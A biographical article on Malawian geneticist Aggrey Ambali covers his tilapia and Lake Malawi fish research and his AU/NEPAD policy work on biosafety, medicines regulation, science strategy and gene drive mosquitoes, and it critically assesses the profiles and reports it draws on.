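# Aggrey Ambali: Malawian geneticist and African Union science policy official

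## His posts and training, according to public profiles

Aggrey Ambali is a Malawian geneticist who studied fish, taught biology at the University of Malawi and then spent about two decades in science policy for the African Union (AU), the organisation of Africa's 55 states. He appears in AU documents mainly because he coordinated three of its expert panels, on biotechnology, science strategy and emerging technologies. The emerging technologies panel wrote early continental papers on artificial intelligence. Most public information about his career comes from short profiles on the websites of institutions he worked for or advised. These profiles agree on the outline of his career but give few dates, and several are outdated.

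### The AU, NEPAD and AUDA-NEPAD

NEPAD, the New Partnership for Africa's Development, began in 2001 as a programme and later became the African Union Development Agency, or AUDA-NEPAD. African leaders adopted the programme that July at a summit in Lusaka. AUDA-NEPAD's *NEPAD@20 Symposium* (2021) lists its four aims: to end poverty, promote sustainable growth, integrate Africa into the world economy and speed up the empowerment of women. A secretariat in Midrand, South Africa, managed it. According to AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union (AU) turned this secretariat into the NEPAD Planning and Coordinating Agency in 2010 and brought it into the AU's systems. In July 2018 the AU's heads of state decided to turn that agency into AUDA-NEPAD. According to the AU, they also asked the African Union Commission, its secretariat in Addis Ababa, to prepare a statute for the new body for the January 2019 summit.

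Ambali's profiles call his employer "NEPAD", "the NEPAD Agency" or "AUDA-NEPAD". These are names for the same organization at different dates, so the name a profile uses is a clue to when it was written.

Ambali organised expert panels as a member of AUDA-NEPAD's staff and did not sit on the African Union's emerging technologies panel (APET) as an appointed expert. A directorate is a standing department of the agency with its own staff and director, while an expert panel is a group of outside specialists who advise the AU and its member states. *The African Union High Level Panel on Emerging Technologies Appoints Two New Members* (AUDA-NEPAD, 2022) reports on a Johannesburg meeting that included both agency staff and outside experts. The chairperson of the AU Commission had just appointed two experts to APET: William Wasswa, a Ugandan senior lecturer in biomedical engineering, for East Africa,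 and Abubakar Sani Sambo, a Nigerian professor of mechanical engineering, for West Africa. Amine Idriss Adoum, who was agency staff like Ambali, welcomed the members as head of a directorate.

### Degrees, university and the move to NEPAD

The fullest account of Ambali's academic career is *Aggrey Ambali*, a profile from the International Livestock Research Institute (ILRI), where he sat on the biosciences hub's advisory panel. He took a bachelor's degree in agriculture at the University of Malawi, a master's at the Asian Institute of Technology in Thailand and a doctorate in population genetics at Dalhousie University in Canada. ILRI gives the subject of the master's as fish breeding, while the African Academy of Sciences gives it as aquaculture. They probably don't disagree, since both name the same institute and fish breeding is a branch of aquaculture. Neither source dates any of the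 three degrees, and the years can't be inferred from his teaching career because university lecturers often take a higher degree after they start work.

He taught fisheries, aquatic biology and genetics at the University of Malawi from 1991 to 2004. During that time he headed the Department of Biological Sciences and, for four years, chaired the university's research and publications committee. ILRI also credits him with winning grants that paid for research facilities in molecular biology and ecology, which postgraduates were still using when the institute wrote its profile. He became a full professor of biology in 2003. That year TWAS, an academy of sciences for the developing world, gave him its Young Scientist Award in biology for his contribution to research and development in Malawi.

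No profile gives the date he joined NEPAD. ILRI dates the end of his teaching to 2004, and *Dr. Aggrey Ambali*, a staff profile from the Institute on Ethics and Policy for Innovation at McMaster University in Canada, lists him as coordinating the AU's biotechnology panel from 2005. He most likely changed employers in 2004 or 2005, although he could have worked for both for a while.

ILRI and the African Academy of Sciences list four posts he held at NEPAD. He coordinated science and technology for the southern African region and the African Biosciences Initiative, a NEPAD science programme. He was also director of policy alignment and programme development, and head of the NEPAD Science, Technology and Innovation Hub, the office that ran the agency's programmes in education, health, and science and technology. The order of the last two posts is unclear. ILRI describes the hub post as his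 current job and the directorship as one of the "other positions" he had held. The McMaster profile, which otherwise seems to run backwards from his latest post, lists the directorship before the hub, which suggests that the hub came first. Without dates from the agency, it is impossible to tell whether McMaster's list is out of order or he held the two posts at overlapping times.

The African Academy of Sciences elected him a fellow in agricultural and nutritional sciences in 2013. Around that time he also sat on several outside bodies, including the governing council of the University of Namibia and the innovation council of COMESA, the common market of eastern and southern Africa. He also chaired the management committee of ABNE, NEPAD's service for national biosafety regulators.

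McMaster University also lists two later posts for Ambali at AUDA-NEPAD: Senior Advisor on Science, Technology and Innovation, and "Supervisor" of a funding directorate. It gives his present post as Senior Policy Advisor at its Institute on Ethics and Policy for Innovation. No newer post is on public record.

| Date | Post, degree or honour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | BSc in agriculture, University of Malawi | ILRI |
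| Not given | MSc in aquaculture (or fish breeding), Asian Institute of Technology, Thailand | African Academy of Sciences |
| Not given | PhD in population genetics, Dalhousie University, Canada | ILRI |
| 1991–2004 | Teacher of fisheries, aquatic biology and genetics, University of Malawi | ILRI |
| 2003 | Full professor of biology; TWAS Young Scientist Award | ILRI |
| From about 2004–05 | NEPAD: coordinator of science and technology for southern Africa; coordinator of the African Biosciences Initiative; director of policy alignment and programme development (separate dates not given) | ILRI |
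| 2013 | Fellow of the African Academy of Sciences | African Academy of Sciences |
| In post before APET began in 2016; start and end not given | Head of NEPAD's Science, Technology and Innovation Hub | African Academy of Sciences |
| Not given; probably after 2018 | Supervisor of the technical cooperation directorate, AUDA-NEPAD | Institute on Ethics and Policy for Innovation |
| Not given | Senior Advisor on Science, Technology and Innovation, AUDA-NEPAD | Institute on Ethics and Policy for Innovation |
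| Start not given | Senior Policy Advisor, McMaster University | Institute on Ethics and Policy for Innovation |

### The technical cooperation post

McMaster calls him "Supervisor of the Technical Cooperation and Program Fund Directorate" but gives no dates for the post. No known AU or AUDA-NEPAD document names him in that role.

In its strategic plan for 2020 to 2023, AUDA-NEPAD (2020) divided project work among four directorates. Programme Innovation and Planning finds an entry point in a country or region, writes the concept note, runs the feasibility studies and tests a prototype. Programme Delivery and Coordination negotiates grant agreements, signs them for the chief executive when he directs it to, and carries out the project. Knowledge Management and Programme Evaluation reviews the project at mid-term and can recommend that the agency redesign or cancel it. Technical Cooperation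 and Programme Funding leads the search for funds from governments, donors and private companies, helps negotiate the financing, and markets projects at development finance meetings.

In its *Resource Mobilisation Strategy* for 2021 to 2024, AUDA-NEPAD put its ideal need for the four years from 2020 at US$399.49 million and expected its allocation from the AU budget to cover about a third. The technical cooperation directorate was to lead the effort to raise more. The planners conceded that the agency would reach none of its three financing scenarios by 2024, because it had struggled to absorb new money. They instead aimed to triple the 2021 programme budget and raise about US$100 million by 2024. Programme money from outside partners had fallen from about US$32 million in 2017 to US$8.4 million in 2019, partly because many projects had finished their implementation phase. It was US$19.1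 million for 2021.

The agency passes on much of the money it raises. Of US$52 million for its programme to harmonise the regulation of medicines, for example, US$42.1 million went to country programmes and US$9.9 million to the agency. The planners used figures like these to argue that every dollar for the agency brings in roughly five for projects in member states. Their examples range from about three dollars to more than twenty, so the five-to-one ratio is better read as a selling point than as a forecast.

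AUDA-NEPAD's *Resource Mobilisation and Partnerships* (2022) describes the directorate's work in 2021. That year the agency's staff started, negotiated or managed more than 20 technical and legal agreements. They had funding proposals worth over US$25 million under review with funders such as the African Development Bank and Sweden's aid agency, and they held annual consultations with the German and Chinese governments and with Japan's development agency. The proposal to Sweden was for a programme that helps African countries measure their science and innovation. Ambali's long experience of running NEPAD's science programmes would have been relevant to this work, and McMaster lists "resource mobilization" among the things he had already led at the science hub. It is not known whether he headed the directorate in 2021 or in any other particular year.

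His exact title is also uncertain. Besides "Supervisor", the agency used at least one other term for someone in temporary charge. Its programme for a June 2021 event listed Martin Bwalya as "Ag Director", meaning acting director, of Knowledge Management and Programme Evaluation (AUDA-NEPAD, 2021). Ambali may have overseen the funding directorate alongside another job while it had no director, or "Supervisor" may simply be the wording that he or McMaster chose. The one line of evidence fits either reading and is not enough to call him the directorate's director.

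Ambali probably took on the directorate after 2018, late in his time at the agency, because AUDA-NEPAD came out of the 2018 decision and the directorate appears under this name in a strategic plan first drafted in December 2019. By 2025 Patrick Abdoulaye Manké was AUDA-NEPAD's head of partnerships, according to a speaker's biography from JICA, the Japanese development agency. That post may or may not correspond to the one Ambali held.

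### Where the profiles mislead

More than one page online still says that Ambali "currently" heads NEPAD's science hub. One is ACTS's *Prof. Aggrey Ambali*, an undated page from the African Centre for Technology Studies. CPHIA 2021's *Aggrey Ambali, PhD*, on a 2021 conference website, has the same text word for word. It doesn't confirm that he still ran the hub in 2021, because it places him at "the NEPAD Agency", a name the AU had already replaced. The conference organisers had almost certainly reused an old biography. They also put "South Africa" after his affiliation, which is where the agency has its offices; the African Academy of Sciences lists his country as Malawi.

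ILRI, the African Academy of Sciences, ACTS and the conference organisers all describe his work at the hub in nearly the same sentence, about overseeing programmes in education, health, and science and technology. They must have drawn on a common text, perhaps one that he or his office supplied, so the four profiles are closer to one source than to four. His degrees and professorship are not in serious doubt because nothing contradicts them, but the number of pages that repeat them adds little evidence.

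ILRI's undated profile mentions his election to the academy in 2013 and says he "recently" coordinated the panel on science strategy, which the AU appointed in July 2012, so it dates from 2013 or somewhat later. The academy's profile, also undated, describes him as setting up the emerging technologies panel, so it predates the panel's start in 2016. It is probably the later of the two, because it puts his seats on the Namibian and COMESA councils in the past tense, while ILRI uses the present. Together, the profiles suggest that he was head of the hub in the mid-2010s. No profile gives the year he stopped.

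The hardest conflict to resolve is over Ambali's role in APET. According to McMaster, he coordinated the panel from 2016 to 2020, but APET texts from 2021, 2023 and 2024 list him in its secretariat, the staff who organise the panel's work and help draft its papers. Both could be right. AUDA-NEPAD named Justina Dugbazah as coordinator by April 2022, which fits McMaster's end date. Ambali could have handed the role to her, or to someone before her, and stayed in the secretariat as a senior adviser. The later lists may also credit people for drafting they had done years before, since reports of this kind can take a long time to appear.

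If APET's lists were current when published, Ambali was still working with AU staff in 2024, and he either came to McMaster after that or held both roles at once. If the lists were credits for past work, he could have left AUDA-NEPAD at any time after 2020. McMaster doesn't give the year he left the agency or the year he joined the institute.

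## His research on the fish of Malawi

In his doctoral thesis, *Relationship between domestication and genetic diversity of Oreochromis species in Malawi*, Ambali studied what happens to the genes of a wild fish when farmers breed it in ponds. The fish was *Oreochromis shiranus*, a tilapia native to Malawi that smallholders raise for food. It has two subspecies, one from Lake Malawi and one from Lake Chilwa, a smaller lake to the south. His profiles don't say when he finished the doctorate, but the digital library of Canada's International Development Research Centre lists the thesis under 1996, so he finished in about that year, some five years after he began teaching.

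### How farming changes a fish's genes

A gene can come in several versions, called alleles. A population with many alleles gives breeders more to select from and has a better chance of surviving a new disease or a change in the water. Farming tends to reduce the number of alleles. Farmers usually stock a pond with a few fish, which carry only some of the alleles found in the lake; geneticists call this a founder effect. Each parent then passes on one of its two copies of each gene at random, so a small stock permanently loses some alleles, a process called genetic drift.

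Hybridisation, or breeding between species, can add alleles to a stock, but it also makes the species harder to tell apart. This happens especially when the hybrids breed with one parent species and pass on genes from the other (introgression).

Ambali counted alleles using microsatellites, stretches of DNA in which the same few letters repeat many times. The number of repeats varies between individuals, and each length counts as a separate allele. Most microsatellites have no known effect on the fish, so losing alleles is a sign of a shrinking gene pool but not, by itself, of slower growth or worse health. Ambali, Doyle and Cook worked on such markers for Malawi's tilapias as part of a Canadian-funded research network on African tilapias (*Development of polymorphic microsatellite DNA systems for phylogenetic analysis of tilapia*, 1996).

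### The 1999 study of farm stocks

The main published result came three years after the thesis. Ambali, Doyle and Cook (1999) studied genetic changes in *Oreochromis shiranus* associated with the early stages of fish farming in Malawi. They compared 14 wild and farmed populations of the species, and one population of the related *O. mossambicus*, at five microsatellite loci, which are fixed places in the DNA. The mean number of alleles per locus ranged from 4.4 to 13.2 across populations, and was higher in wild populations than in farmed ones. Other measures of diversity gave the same ranking. Farm stocks that had been founded earlier were less diverse.

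The typical gap between a farm stock and a wild one was probably less than threefold. Changadeya, Malekano and Ambali (2003), in *Potential of genetics for aquaculture development in Africa*, quote 4.4 and 13.2 as the farm and wild figures, but in the original study they are the two ends of a range.

A standard formula shows why a stock's age should matter. Geneticists often measure diversity as the chance that two copies of a gene, drawn at random from a population, are different alleles. N fish carry 2N copies of the gene, so if they breed at random, any two copies in the next generation have a 1 in 2N chance of descending from the same one. The stock therefore keeps a fraction (1 − 1/2N)^t of its diversity after t generations. For example, a hypothetical stock of 25 breeding fish would keep 98% of its diversity after one generation and about 67% after 20. N is the effective number of breeders,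 which is usually well below the number of fish in the pond because a few parents produce most of the young. The number of alleles falls faster than this measure because rare alleles, which contribute little to it, are lost first.

The formula assumes closed ponds, which Malawian farmers did not keep. Ambali and his co-authors grouped the farm stocks by genetic similarity and found three clusters. One came from Lakes Chilwa and Chiuta and had spread across the country. Another came from Lakes Malawi and Malombe. The third consisted of hybrids between *O. shiranus* and *O. mossambicus*, which had interbred in the farmers' ponds.

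Ambali and colleagues found that the known pattern of fish exchanges among farmers, together with the hybridisation, strongly influenced how the fish differed genetically from farm to farm. Standard models of population genetics predict that two populations will differ more the longer they have been separate and the farther apart they live, because fewer migrants pass between them. These predictions can fail when farmers move young fish themselves. Farms at opposite ends of the country can share a gene pool if one stocked the other, and neighbouring farms have separate ones if their fish came from different lakes. The researchers concluded that the social and economic conditions behind farmers' choices explained and predicted the genetic changes better than time and distance did.

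That conclusion is a little too broad for the results. Time did predict how much diversity a stock had lost. The case against the standard models is much stronger for which farms resemble each other, which the exchanges explain. Five loci are also a small sample of a genome, and farm stocks of different ages may have had different founders, so the link with age does not prove that drift alone caused the loss.

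A later study from Ambali's old department shows how much the exchange records matter to the argument. In *Genetic diversity and structure of potamodromous Opsaridium microlepis (Günther) populations*, Changadeya, Stima and colleagues (2013) sampled 200 mpasa, a fish that swims up rivers to spawn, from four rivers that feed Lake Malawi. The correlation between genetic and geographical distance was only 0.18, well within what chance would produce, even though no farmer had been moving these fish between ponds. Four rivers make a weak test, but the result suggests that a distance model can fail for reasons other than human trade. Ambali, Doyle and Cook could blame the farmers because they knew who had exchanged fish with whom.

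### Advice to fish farmers

In 2003, Ambali and two Malawian colleagues drew practical lessons from this work. Changadeya and colleagues describe small ponds that dry out in droughts, so that farmers lose their breeding fish, and smallholders who recycle fish "seed" as they do maize seed and see little value in improved strains. In small trials in Malawi between 1997 and 1999, wild *O. shiranus* had grown faster than the farmed stocks. That fits the idea that farming had weakened the stocks, although a growth trial can't distinguish the effects of inbreeding from those of poor selection of parents or crossing with another species.

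They proposed breeding better native fish and discouraging imports of improved strains. They acknowledged that this meant forgoing faster-growing fish. An improved strain of Nile tilapia was reported to grow 85% faster than other farmed strains in the Philippines, and farmers in Zambia and Zimbabwe had taken up Nile tilapia because it outgrew the local species. But Nile tilapia had already crossed with *O. mossambicus* in the Limpopo river. They thought selective breeding of native species within their home waters would raise yields without much harm to wild populations, but warned that it is slow and expensive, and that governments and donors seldom pay for it long enough.

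The same article also discusses genetic engineering, which Ambali soon took up as a policy official. Transgenic tilapia with a salmon growth hormone gene had grown to three times the size of their ordinary siblings in seven months. No African country was using the technique in fish farming. The three authors expected commercial farming to take some time, because the fish might escape, pass the gene to wild relatives or put off consumers.

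### Overfished lake stocks

Fishing can also shrink a population, and Ambali helped test whether it had the same genetic effect as farming. The study covered chambo, three *Oreochromis* species that are among Malawi's favourite food fish. Catches had fallen from about 17,000 tonnes a year in the early 1980s to around 3,000. In a chapter of *The Chambo Restoration Strategic Plan*, edited by Banda, Jamu and colleagues (2005), Dalitso Kafumbata and Ambali analysed six microsatellite loci in 437 fish caught in four lakeshore districts in 2000. They found a mean of 13 to 18 alleles per locus. Only about 6% of the genetic variation lay between populations, which they took as evidence that chambo move widely around the lake. They concluded that chambo had declined in number but lost little genetic diversity, and could recover.

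The diversity is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the stocks were coping with the fishing. By the formula above, a lake population with thousands of breeders would lose almost no diversity in two decades, however steeply catches fell. Depending on the population, 49% to 68% of fish carried two different alleles at a typical locus, well below the 85% to 91% expected under random mating. Inbreeding could cause this shortfall, as could alleles that the laboratory test missed or a sample that mixed separate breeding groups. Separate breeding groups would be hard to reconcile with chambo mingling freely.

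### What later genetic work changed

Newer methods examine thousands of sites in the genome, compared with the five or six Ambali used. Much of the later work on farmed and wild tilapia comes from Tanzania and South Africa, so it tests the general pattern more than Malawi's own stocks.

Later studies partly support the contrast between farmed and wild fish. In *Assessing the genetic diversity of farmed and wild Rufiji tilapia* (2020), a Tanzanian study, the two farmed populations were among the least diverse, but four of the wild populations were no more diverse. *Genetic assessment of farmed Oreochromis mossambicus populations in South Africa* (2025) gives the same account of drift and inbreeding in small farm stocks that Ambali relied on in the 1990s, and treats wild populations as a reserve of diversity for farmers.

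Hybridisation now looks more widespread and more complicated. *Ancient and Recent Hybridization in the Oreochromis Cichlid Fishes* (2024) analysed the genomes of 575 fish from 23 species, with a focus on Tanzania. It reports several recent crosses between native and introduced species in the wild, linked to fish farming and the stocking of lakes and rivers, which supports the worry about imported strains. It also reports that tilapia species exchanged genes long before anyone farmed them, and that one species probably arose from a cross. Hybridisation can therefore create diversity as well as erase it, a possibility that the 2003 article's language of "genetic purity" largely leaves out.

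Some mixing may also happen before the fish reach a farm. According to *Whole genome resequencing data enables a targeted SNP panel for conservation*, African farmers often collect breeding fish from waters where several species live together. The researchers used single-letter differences in DNA to build a set of markers that can help find purebred populations worth protecting.

### Fish names, reef counts and the food web

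In his other work on Lake Malawi, Ambali studied which fish live there and how people use them. For *Relationship between Local and Scientific Names of Fishes in Lake Malawi/Nyasa* (2001), Ambali, Kabwazi and colleagues visited 20 lakeside villages in 1999 and 2000. They showed groups of 15 to 40 fishermen photographs of 106 species and colour forms, and asked each group to agree on each one's local name.

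They collected 536 names. Each species had about ten on average, and nearly 70% of the names were recorded in only one village. Names depended partly on language. "Chambo" was common among Nyanja and Yao speakers, while Tonga speakers mostly said "chambu" or "katungulu". Trade also seems to have affected how many names a fish had. Offshore fish sold in markets over a wide area had fewer names than fish from the shallows, which people mostly ate at home.

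The researchers also inferred that fishermen distinguish fish about as finely as biologists do, partly because 64% of the names each applied to a single species. That figure overstates the evidence, since many names were recorded only once and so could apply to only one species. The researchers acknowledged that photographs do not show a fish's size or habitat, and that they had not worked out how villagers classify fish.

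*Species abundance and distribution of mbuna in Lake Malawi National Park* (Ambali, Malekano and colleagues, 2003) reports a survey of mbuna, small, colourful cichlids that live among the lake's rocks and rarely travel far. In March and April 2002, divers counted 22,966 fish at 26 sites in the park and eight outside it. They worked mainly along strips 25 metres long and 2 metres wide, at depths from 2 to 15 metres. Almost two-thirds of the fish belonged to one genus, *Pseudotropheus*.

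Diversity was high inside and outside the park. The team concluded that the aquarium trade, which catches mbuna outside the park, probably did little harm to most species, though it might threaten rare ones. They were more worried about people catching mbuna for food. At Mbenji Island, the site beside a seasonal fishing camp had the fewest species and the lowest population density of the four they surveyed. Litter had also built up on the bottom at such sites, so fishing may not be the only cause. The team could not tell whether species had vanished since the last big survey, in 1983, because the earlier divers had gone down to 40 metres and searched beyond their counting strips.

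His department also joined an EU-funded study of the lake's bottom-living fish. The project ran from March 1998 to February 2002 and was coordinated from Dublin. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the partners planned to measure how much fish and invertebrate life there was at each depth, what the fish ate and how many died from fishing. They would then use the results to model the flow of energy through the food web and advise on managing the stocks.

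Ambali (2003) wrote *Partner 7*, the department's seven-page chapter of the final report. The EU record doesn't divide the tasks by partner, and the department's role can't be inferred from his field because the project had another genetics group. Shaw and Carvalho (2003) wrote *Partner 4* for that group, a fisheries genetics laboratory at the University of Hull. Ngatunga (2003) wrote *Partner 9* for Tanzania's fisheries research institute.

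The report's editor, K. Irvine, later worked with three other scientists on a food-web model of the lake (Darwall, Allison and colleagues, 2010). They calculated that only 15.8% of what the bottom community consumed originated on the lake bottom. Most of the rest was dead matter sinking from the open water above. They warned that introducing a foreign fish to raise catches would make the lake less stable and less productive. Ambali was not an author, but he had signed a similar warning in 2003, based on genetics rather than energy flows.

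### How much of the work was his

The 1999 paper is the best evidence of Ambali's own ability. He is its first author, which in biology usually means he did most of the work, and it covers the subject of his thesis. Its main idea, that a geneticist has to know how farmers trade fish, is also the most original in these publications.

His part in the rest is harder to judge. The fish-name survey had ten authors and mostly Japanese funding, and the contact author was Masahide Yuma of Kyoto University. Yuma and a co-author, Yukiko Kada, had already collected local fish names around Lake Biwa in Japan, so the basic design was probably theirs. Kafumbata is first author of the chambo chapter, which relies on Kafumbata's master's thesis at the University of Malawi for its laboratory methods, but the introduction to Banda and colleagues' volume calls it the paper "by Ambali et al.". Ambali was first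 of six authors on the mbuna survey and last of three on the 2003 article, and the last place often goes to the senior scientist.

By the early 2000s he seems to have been leading research as much as doing laboratory genetics himself. Wisdom Changadeya and Lawrence Malekano each worked with him on more than one of these publications, and Changadeya was still publishing from the department's DNA laboratory in 2013. The University of Malawi's research pages also list Ambali as supervisor of a 2005 master's thesis on how small farming households conserve and use the diversity of their crops and livestock.

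## Biotechnology, biosafety and science strategy at NEPAD

At NEPAD, Ambali organised research more than he conducted it. The agency's documents usually name him as a coordinator or a member of a secretariat, so they show more about his work than about his views. The best evidence of his views is in two 2018 texts on gene drive mosquitoes, one that lists him among its researchers and one that he co-wrote.

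### Shared laboratories

Ambali coordinated the African Biosciences Initiative, through which NEPAD grouped countries into regional networks. Each network had a well-equipped hub that scientists from neighbouring countries could use, because few African universities could afford a modern genetics laboratory and even fewer had enough work to keep one in regular use. The hub for eastern and central Africa was at ILRI in Nairobi, which is why Ambali sat on an advisory panel there. The other hubs were at research institutes in Pretoria, Dakar and Cairo.

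### The biotechnology panel

The AU and NEPAD also appointed a panel to propose a common African position on genetically modified (GM) organisms. The July 2006 draft of its report, the African Union's *Freedom to Innovate* (2006), names 14 members, led by Calestous Juma of Harvard and Ismail Serageldin of the Library of Alexandria. It lists Ambali in the secretariat with John Mugabe and Kelebohile Lekoape. The recommendations were therefore the members', not his, although the secretariat may have drafted some of the text.

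The panel's main proposal resembled the biosciences initiative on a larger scale. Neighbouring countries would form "regional innovation communities", each specialising in the biotechnology that suited its needs. Universities and companies would cluster in "local innovation areas" within them. The panel suggested paying for this through larger research budgets, innovation funds, levies on industry and national lotteries. It also called for a continental biotechnology curriculum, the recruitment of more women into science and a presidential council to ensure that governments carried out the AU's decisions.

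The panel recommended a "co-evolutionary" approach to regulation, in which "safety management goes hand in hand with the development of the technology itself". Regulators start with small, contained experiments and tighten or relax the rules as evidence comes in. Under a strictly precautionary approach, by contrast, a government writes its rules before anyone tests anything and can refuse a product because its harms are uncertain. The panel also wanted governments to consider what they would lose in the long term by *not* adopting a technology.

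Not all the members were inclined to favour biotechnology. One member, the Ethiopian official Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, had led African countries in negotiating the Cartagena Protocol, the UN treaty on moving GM organisms across borders, and had argued for strict precaution.

Co-evolution has a practical advantage, since a regulator who has never handled an application is unlikely to handle the first one well. The risk is that by the time a country passes a law, it may already have laboratories, trained staff and foreign partners that depend on a favourable decision.

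### How ABNE trains regulators

The African Biosafety Network of Expertise (ABNE) put the panel's approach into practice. *Strengthening regulatory capacity for gene drives in Africa* (Glover, Akinbo and colleagues, 2018) reports that NEPAD set up the network in 2008 with Michigan State University and funding from the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation. It also reports that, at the time of writing, 49 AU members had ratified the Cartagena Protocol but only 12 of them had passed biosafety laws.

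ABNE trains the people who decide on applications: officials in national biosafety agencies, members of the national and institutional committees that review experiments, and plant quarantine officers. It offers them workshops, online courses, internships and study tours, and advises governments on draft policies and laws. Its staff began by surveying biosafety officials in 18 countries. They then concentrated on the few countries that had GM research under way and the political will to regulate it, and gave the rest more general help.

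Glover and colleagues wrote that ABNE had mostly succeeded in helping governments word their policies accurately, but acknowledged that it had been less effective at getting the amended texts through government approval. Outside Burkina Faso and a few other countries, passing a law often took five years or more. They also concluded that scientists alone could not persuade lawmakers to act, and that pressure had to come from farmers and consumers who wanted the products. Meanwhile, countries could start field trials under existing rules. Nigeria held trials of GM crops well before its Biosafety Act of 2015, and Uganda ran many under policy and guidelines alone.

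ABNE's neutrality is harder to defend. Glover and colleagues write that NEPAD tries to stay neutral about the laws countries choose, but they add that a country will have no need for biosafety training if its legislation stays restrictive. They criticise strict liability laws, which make developers pay for damage even without fault, because they deter companies and public scientists. The study tours, which they call "seeing is believing" tours, take officials to other countries to see GM crops and working regulatory systems. Regulators could learn a good deal from these tours but still get a one-sided picture.

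Ambali chaired ABNE's management committee and, as head of NEPAD's science hub, ran the office that housed the network. He therefore shares responsibility for its general direction. No known document shows that he taught the network's courses or advised a particular government on its law.

### Medicines and the ten-year science strategy

The hub also housed a programme, begun in 2009, to harmonise the regulation of medicines. Many African regulators had too few staff to assess every new drug, and a manufacturer had to file a different application in each country. Under the programme, regulators in a region agree on common requirements and assess a product together, and each country then makes its own decision. East African countries started in 2012, and western and southern ones in 2015. By 2018 six countries had drawn on the AU's model law on medical products, and NEPAD had designated 11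 centres to train regulators. The AU has since founded the African Medicines Agency, whose treaty took effect in 2021. Ambali was involved mainly as head of the hub, and Margareth Ndomondo-Sigonda, a co-author of the 2018 paper, worked more directly on medicines.

He was closer to STISA-2024, the AU's science strategy for 2014 to 2024, because he coordinated the panel that prepared it. The panel reviewed the AU's earlier science plan of 2005 and proposed a strategy organised around problems instead of scientific fields. Heads of state adopted it in 2014 with six priorities:

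- ending hunger
- preventing and controlling disease
- communication, both physical and digital
- protecting the environment and space
- building society
- creating wealth

These priorities are so broad that almost any research project fits one of them, which made the strategy easy to adopt but hard to evaluate. Its clearest test was an older promise to spend 1% of national income on research and development, and most African countries were still well short of that when the strategy ended. The AU has replaced the strategy with STISA-2034, which covers the following decade.

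### How a gene drive spreads

The question of co-evolution was hardest for gene drives, because a regulator can't easily start small with something built to spread. A parent passes an ordinary copy of a gene to about half of its offspring, but it passes a gene drive to nearly all of them. In the most advanced designs, the drive carries instructions for CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that cuts the matching chromosome at the same place. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, so a mosquito that inherited one copy ends up with two in the cells that make its eggs or sperm.

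The arithmetic comes from population genetics, Ambali's field. Suppose a share q of the gene copies in a mosquito population carry a drive, mosquitoes mate at random and the drive always copies itself. A mosquito then passes on an ordinary copy only if it inherited two of them, which has probability (1 − q)². The drive's share in the next generation is therefore 1 − (1 − q)². A drive that starts at 1% reaches about 2% after one generation, 72% after seven and 99% after nine. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at around 1%. While the drive is rare, its share nearly doubles each generation, so it can spread even if it reduces its carriers' offspring by almost half.

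Researchers want to use gene drives in two ways. *Population suppression* spreads a gene that makes females infertile or nearly all offspring male, so the mosquito population shrinks. *Population alteration* leaves the mosquitoes alive but makes them unable to carry the malaria parasite. An alteration drive has to persist in the wild to work, whereas developers expect a suppression drive to disappear along with its carriers.

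### What the emerging technologies panel recommended

APET, the AU's emerging technologies panel, published *Gene Drives for Malaria Control and Elimination in Africa* in 2018. According to Target Malaria, an international research project developing gene drives, the report was launched on 8 June at the Africa Innovation Summit. The report lists Ambali as both coordinator of the secretariat and one of 11 people under "Research". It is stronger evidence of his own work than the 2006 biotechnology report, although it doesn't show which parts he wrote.

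Bed nets, insecticide and better drugs had prevented an estimated 663 million malaria cases between 2000 and 2015, but the disease persisted in places where more than 80% of people had these protections. Mosquitoes had become resistant to insecticides, and some bit outdoors or early in the evening, when people were not under nets. The case for a gene drive was that it would protect everyone in an area, whether or not they slept under a net. The panel recommended using it alongside existing methods, not as a replacement.

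APET urged African governments to invest in the technology and to pass "enabling legislation" where they needed it. Because mosquitoes cross borders, the panel wanted neighbouring countries to harmonise their rules. It proposed that scientists form an African network that would register studies, review one another's work and regulate itself. It also asked for laboratory and field studies, models of the possible risks, early consultation with communities, and "co-development", meaning that African researchers should help design the projects from the start.

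The report's treatment of risk is its weakest part. The panel concluded that benefits would "almost certainly outweigh any minor risks", yet it also asked for basic research on whether mosquitoes would evolve resistance to the drive and on its effects on health and the environment. The panel relied heavily on evidence from a workshop convened by the foundation of the US National Institutes of Health. Participants there judged that removing *Anopheles gambiae*, a major malaria mosquito, was unlikely to harm biodiversity, partly because few if any predators depend on it. That argument is reasonable. However, Fredros Okumu and Moussa Savadogo, who co-wrote the workshop's results, also appear on APET's research list. Both were qualified for the two roles, but the overlap meant that the report was not an independent check on the workshop.

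APET warned that gene drive technology might have limited effect without a drive for the mosquito *A. funestus*. Most work for Africa had focused on *A. gambiae*, but *A. funestus* caused 80% to 90% of the remaining malaria transmission in parts of south-eastern Tanzania, and only two laboratories could breed it.

The predictions in the two 2018 texts differ widely. APET cited a model in which releases equal to less than 10% of the wild population could lead to eradication within a few years. Glover and colleagues quoted "optimistic estimates" that 1% could be enough to eradicate malaria within a year. By the arithmetic above, a perfect drive would take roughly a year just to spread through one freely mixing population, which leaves little time for the parasite to die out in people or for mosquitoes to carry the drive from village to village. APET's estimate is more plausible, though it also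 assumes good conditions.

### A plan for regulating them

The paper by Glover and colleagues sets out how NEPAD would prepare regulators. Ambali, who headed the hub where Glover worked, is the last of its 13 authors, probably because he was the senior one. The paper is good evidence that he was willing to put his name to its position, but weaker evidence that he wrote it.

The proposal combined ABNE with the medicines programme. A gene drive mosquito is a GM organism released into the environment to prevent disease, so neither environmental nor health regulators can judge it alone. Environmental regulators would assess its safety, including its movement across borders, and health regulators would assess its benefit against malaria. Regional economic blocs would coordinate the decisions, as they already did for medicines. NEPAD would train both groups of regulators and organise study tours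 and public consultation.

The comparison with medicines is useful for organising the work, but it fails on the main point because nobody can opt out of a mosquito that flies in from the next country, and no government can be sure of removing it. A patient can decline a drug, and a regulator can withdraw it. The medicines programme also leaves the final decision to each country, whereas the first country to release a strong gene drive may in effect decide for its neighbours.

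Glover and colleagues wrote that existing biosafety laws were sufficient for emerging technologies. APET was more cautious and thought that rules written for GM crops might need adjusting. On liability, Glover and colleagues objected to strict liability for developers, while APET, drawing on advice about clinical trials, suggested that states take ownership of gene drive trials because no single sponsor would readily bear costs such as insurance. Together, these positions would leave African governments with much of the financial risk.

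Some of the training went ahead. *Taking stock*, a review of whether gene drive researchers have kept to their own principles, describes AUDA-NEPAD's workshops on risk assessment and a programme it set up with the West African Health Organization to develop regulation for genetically modified mosquitoes.

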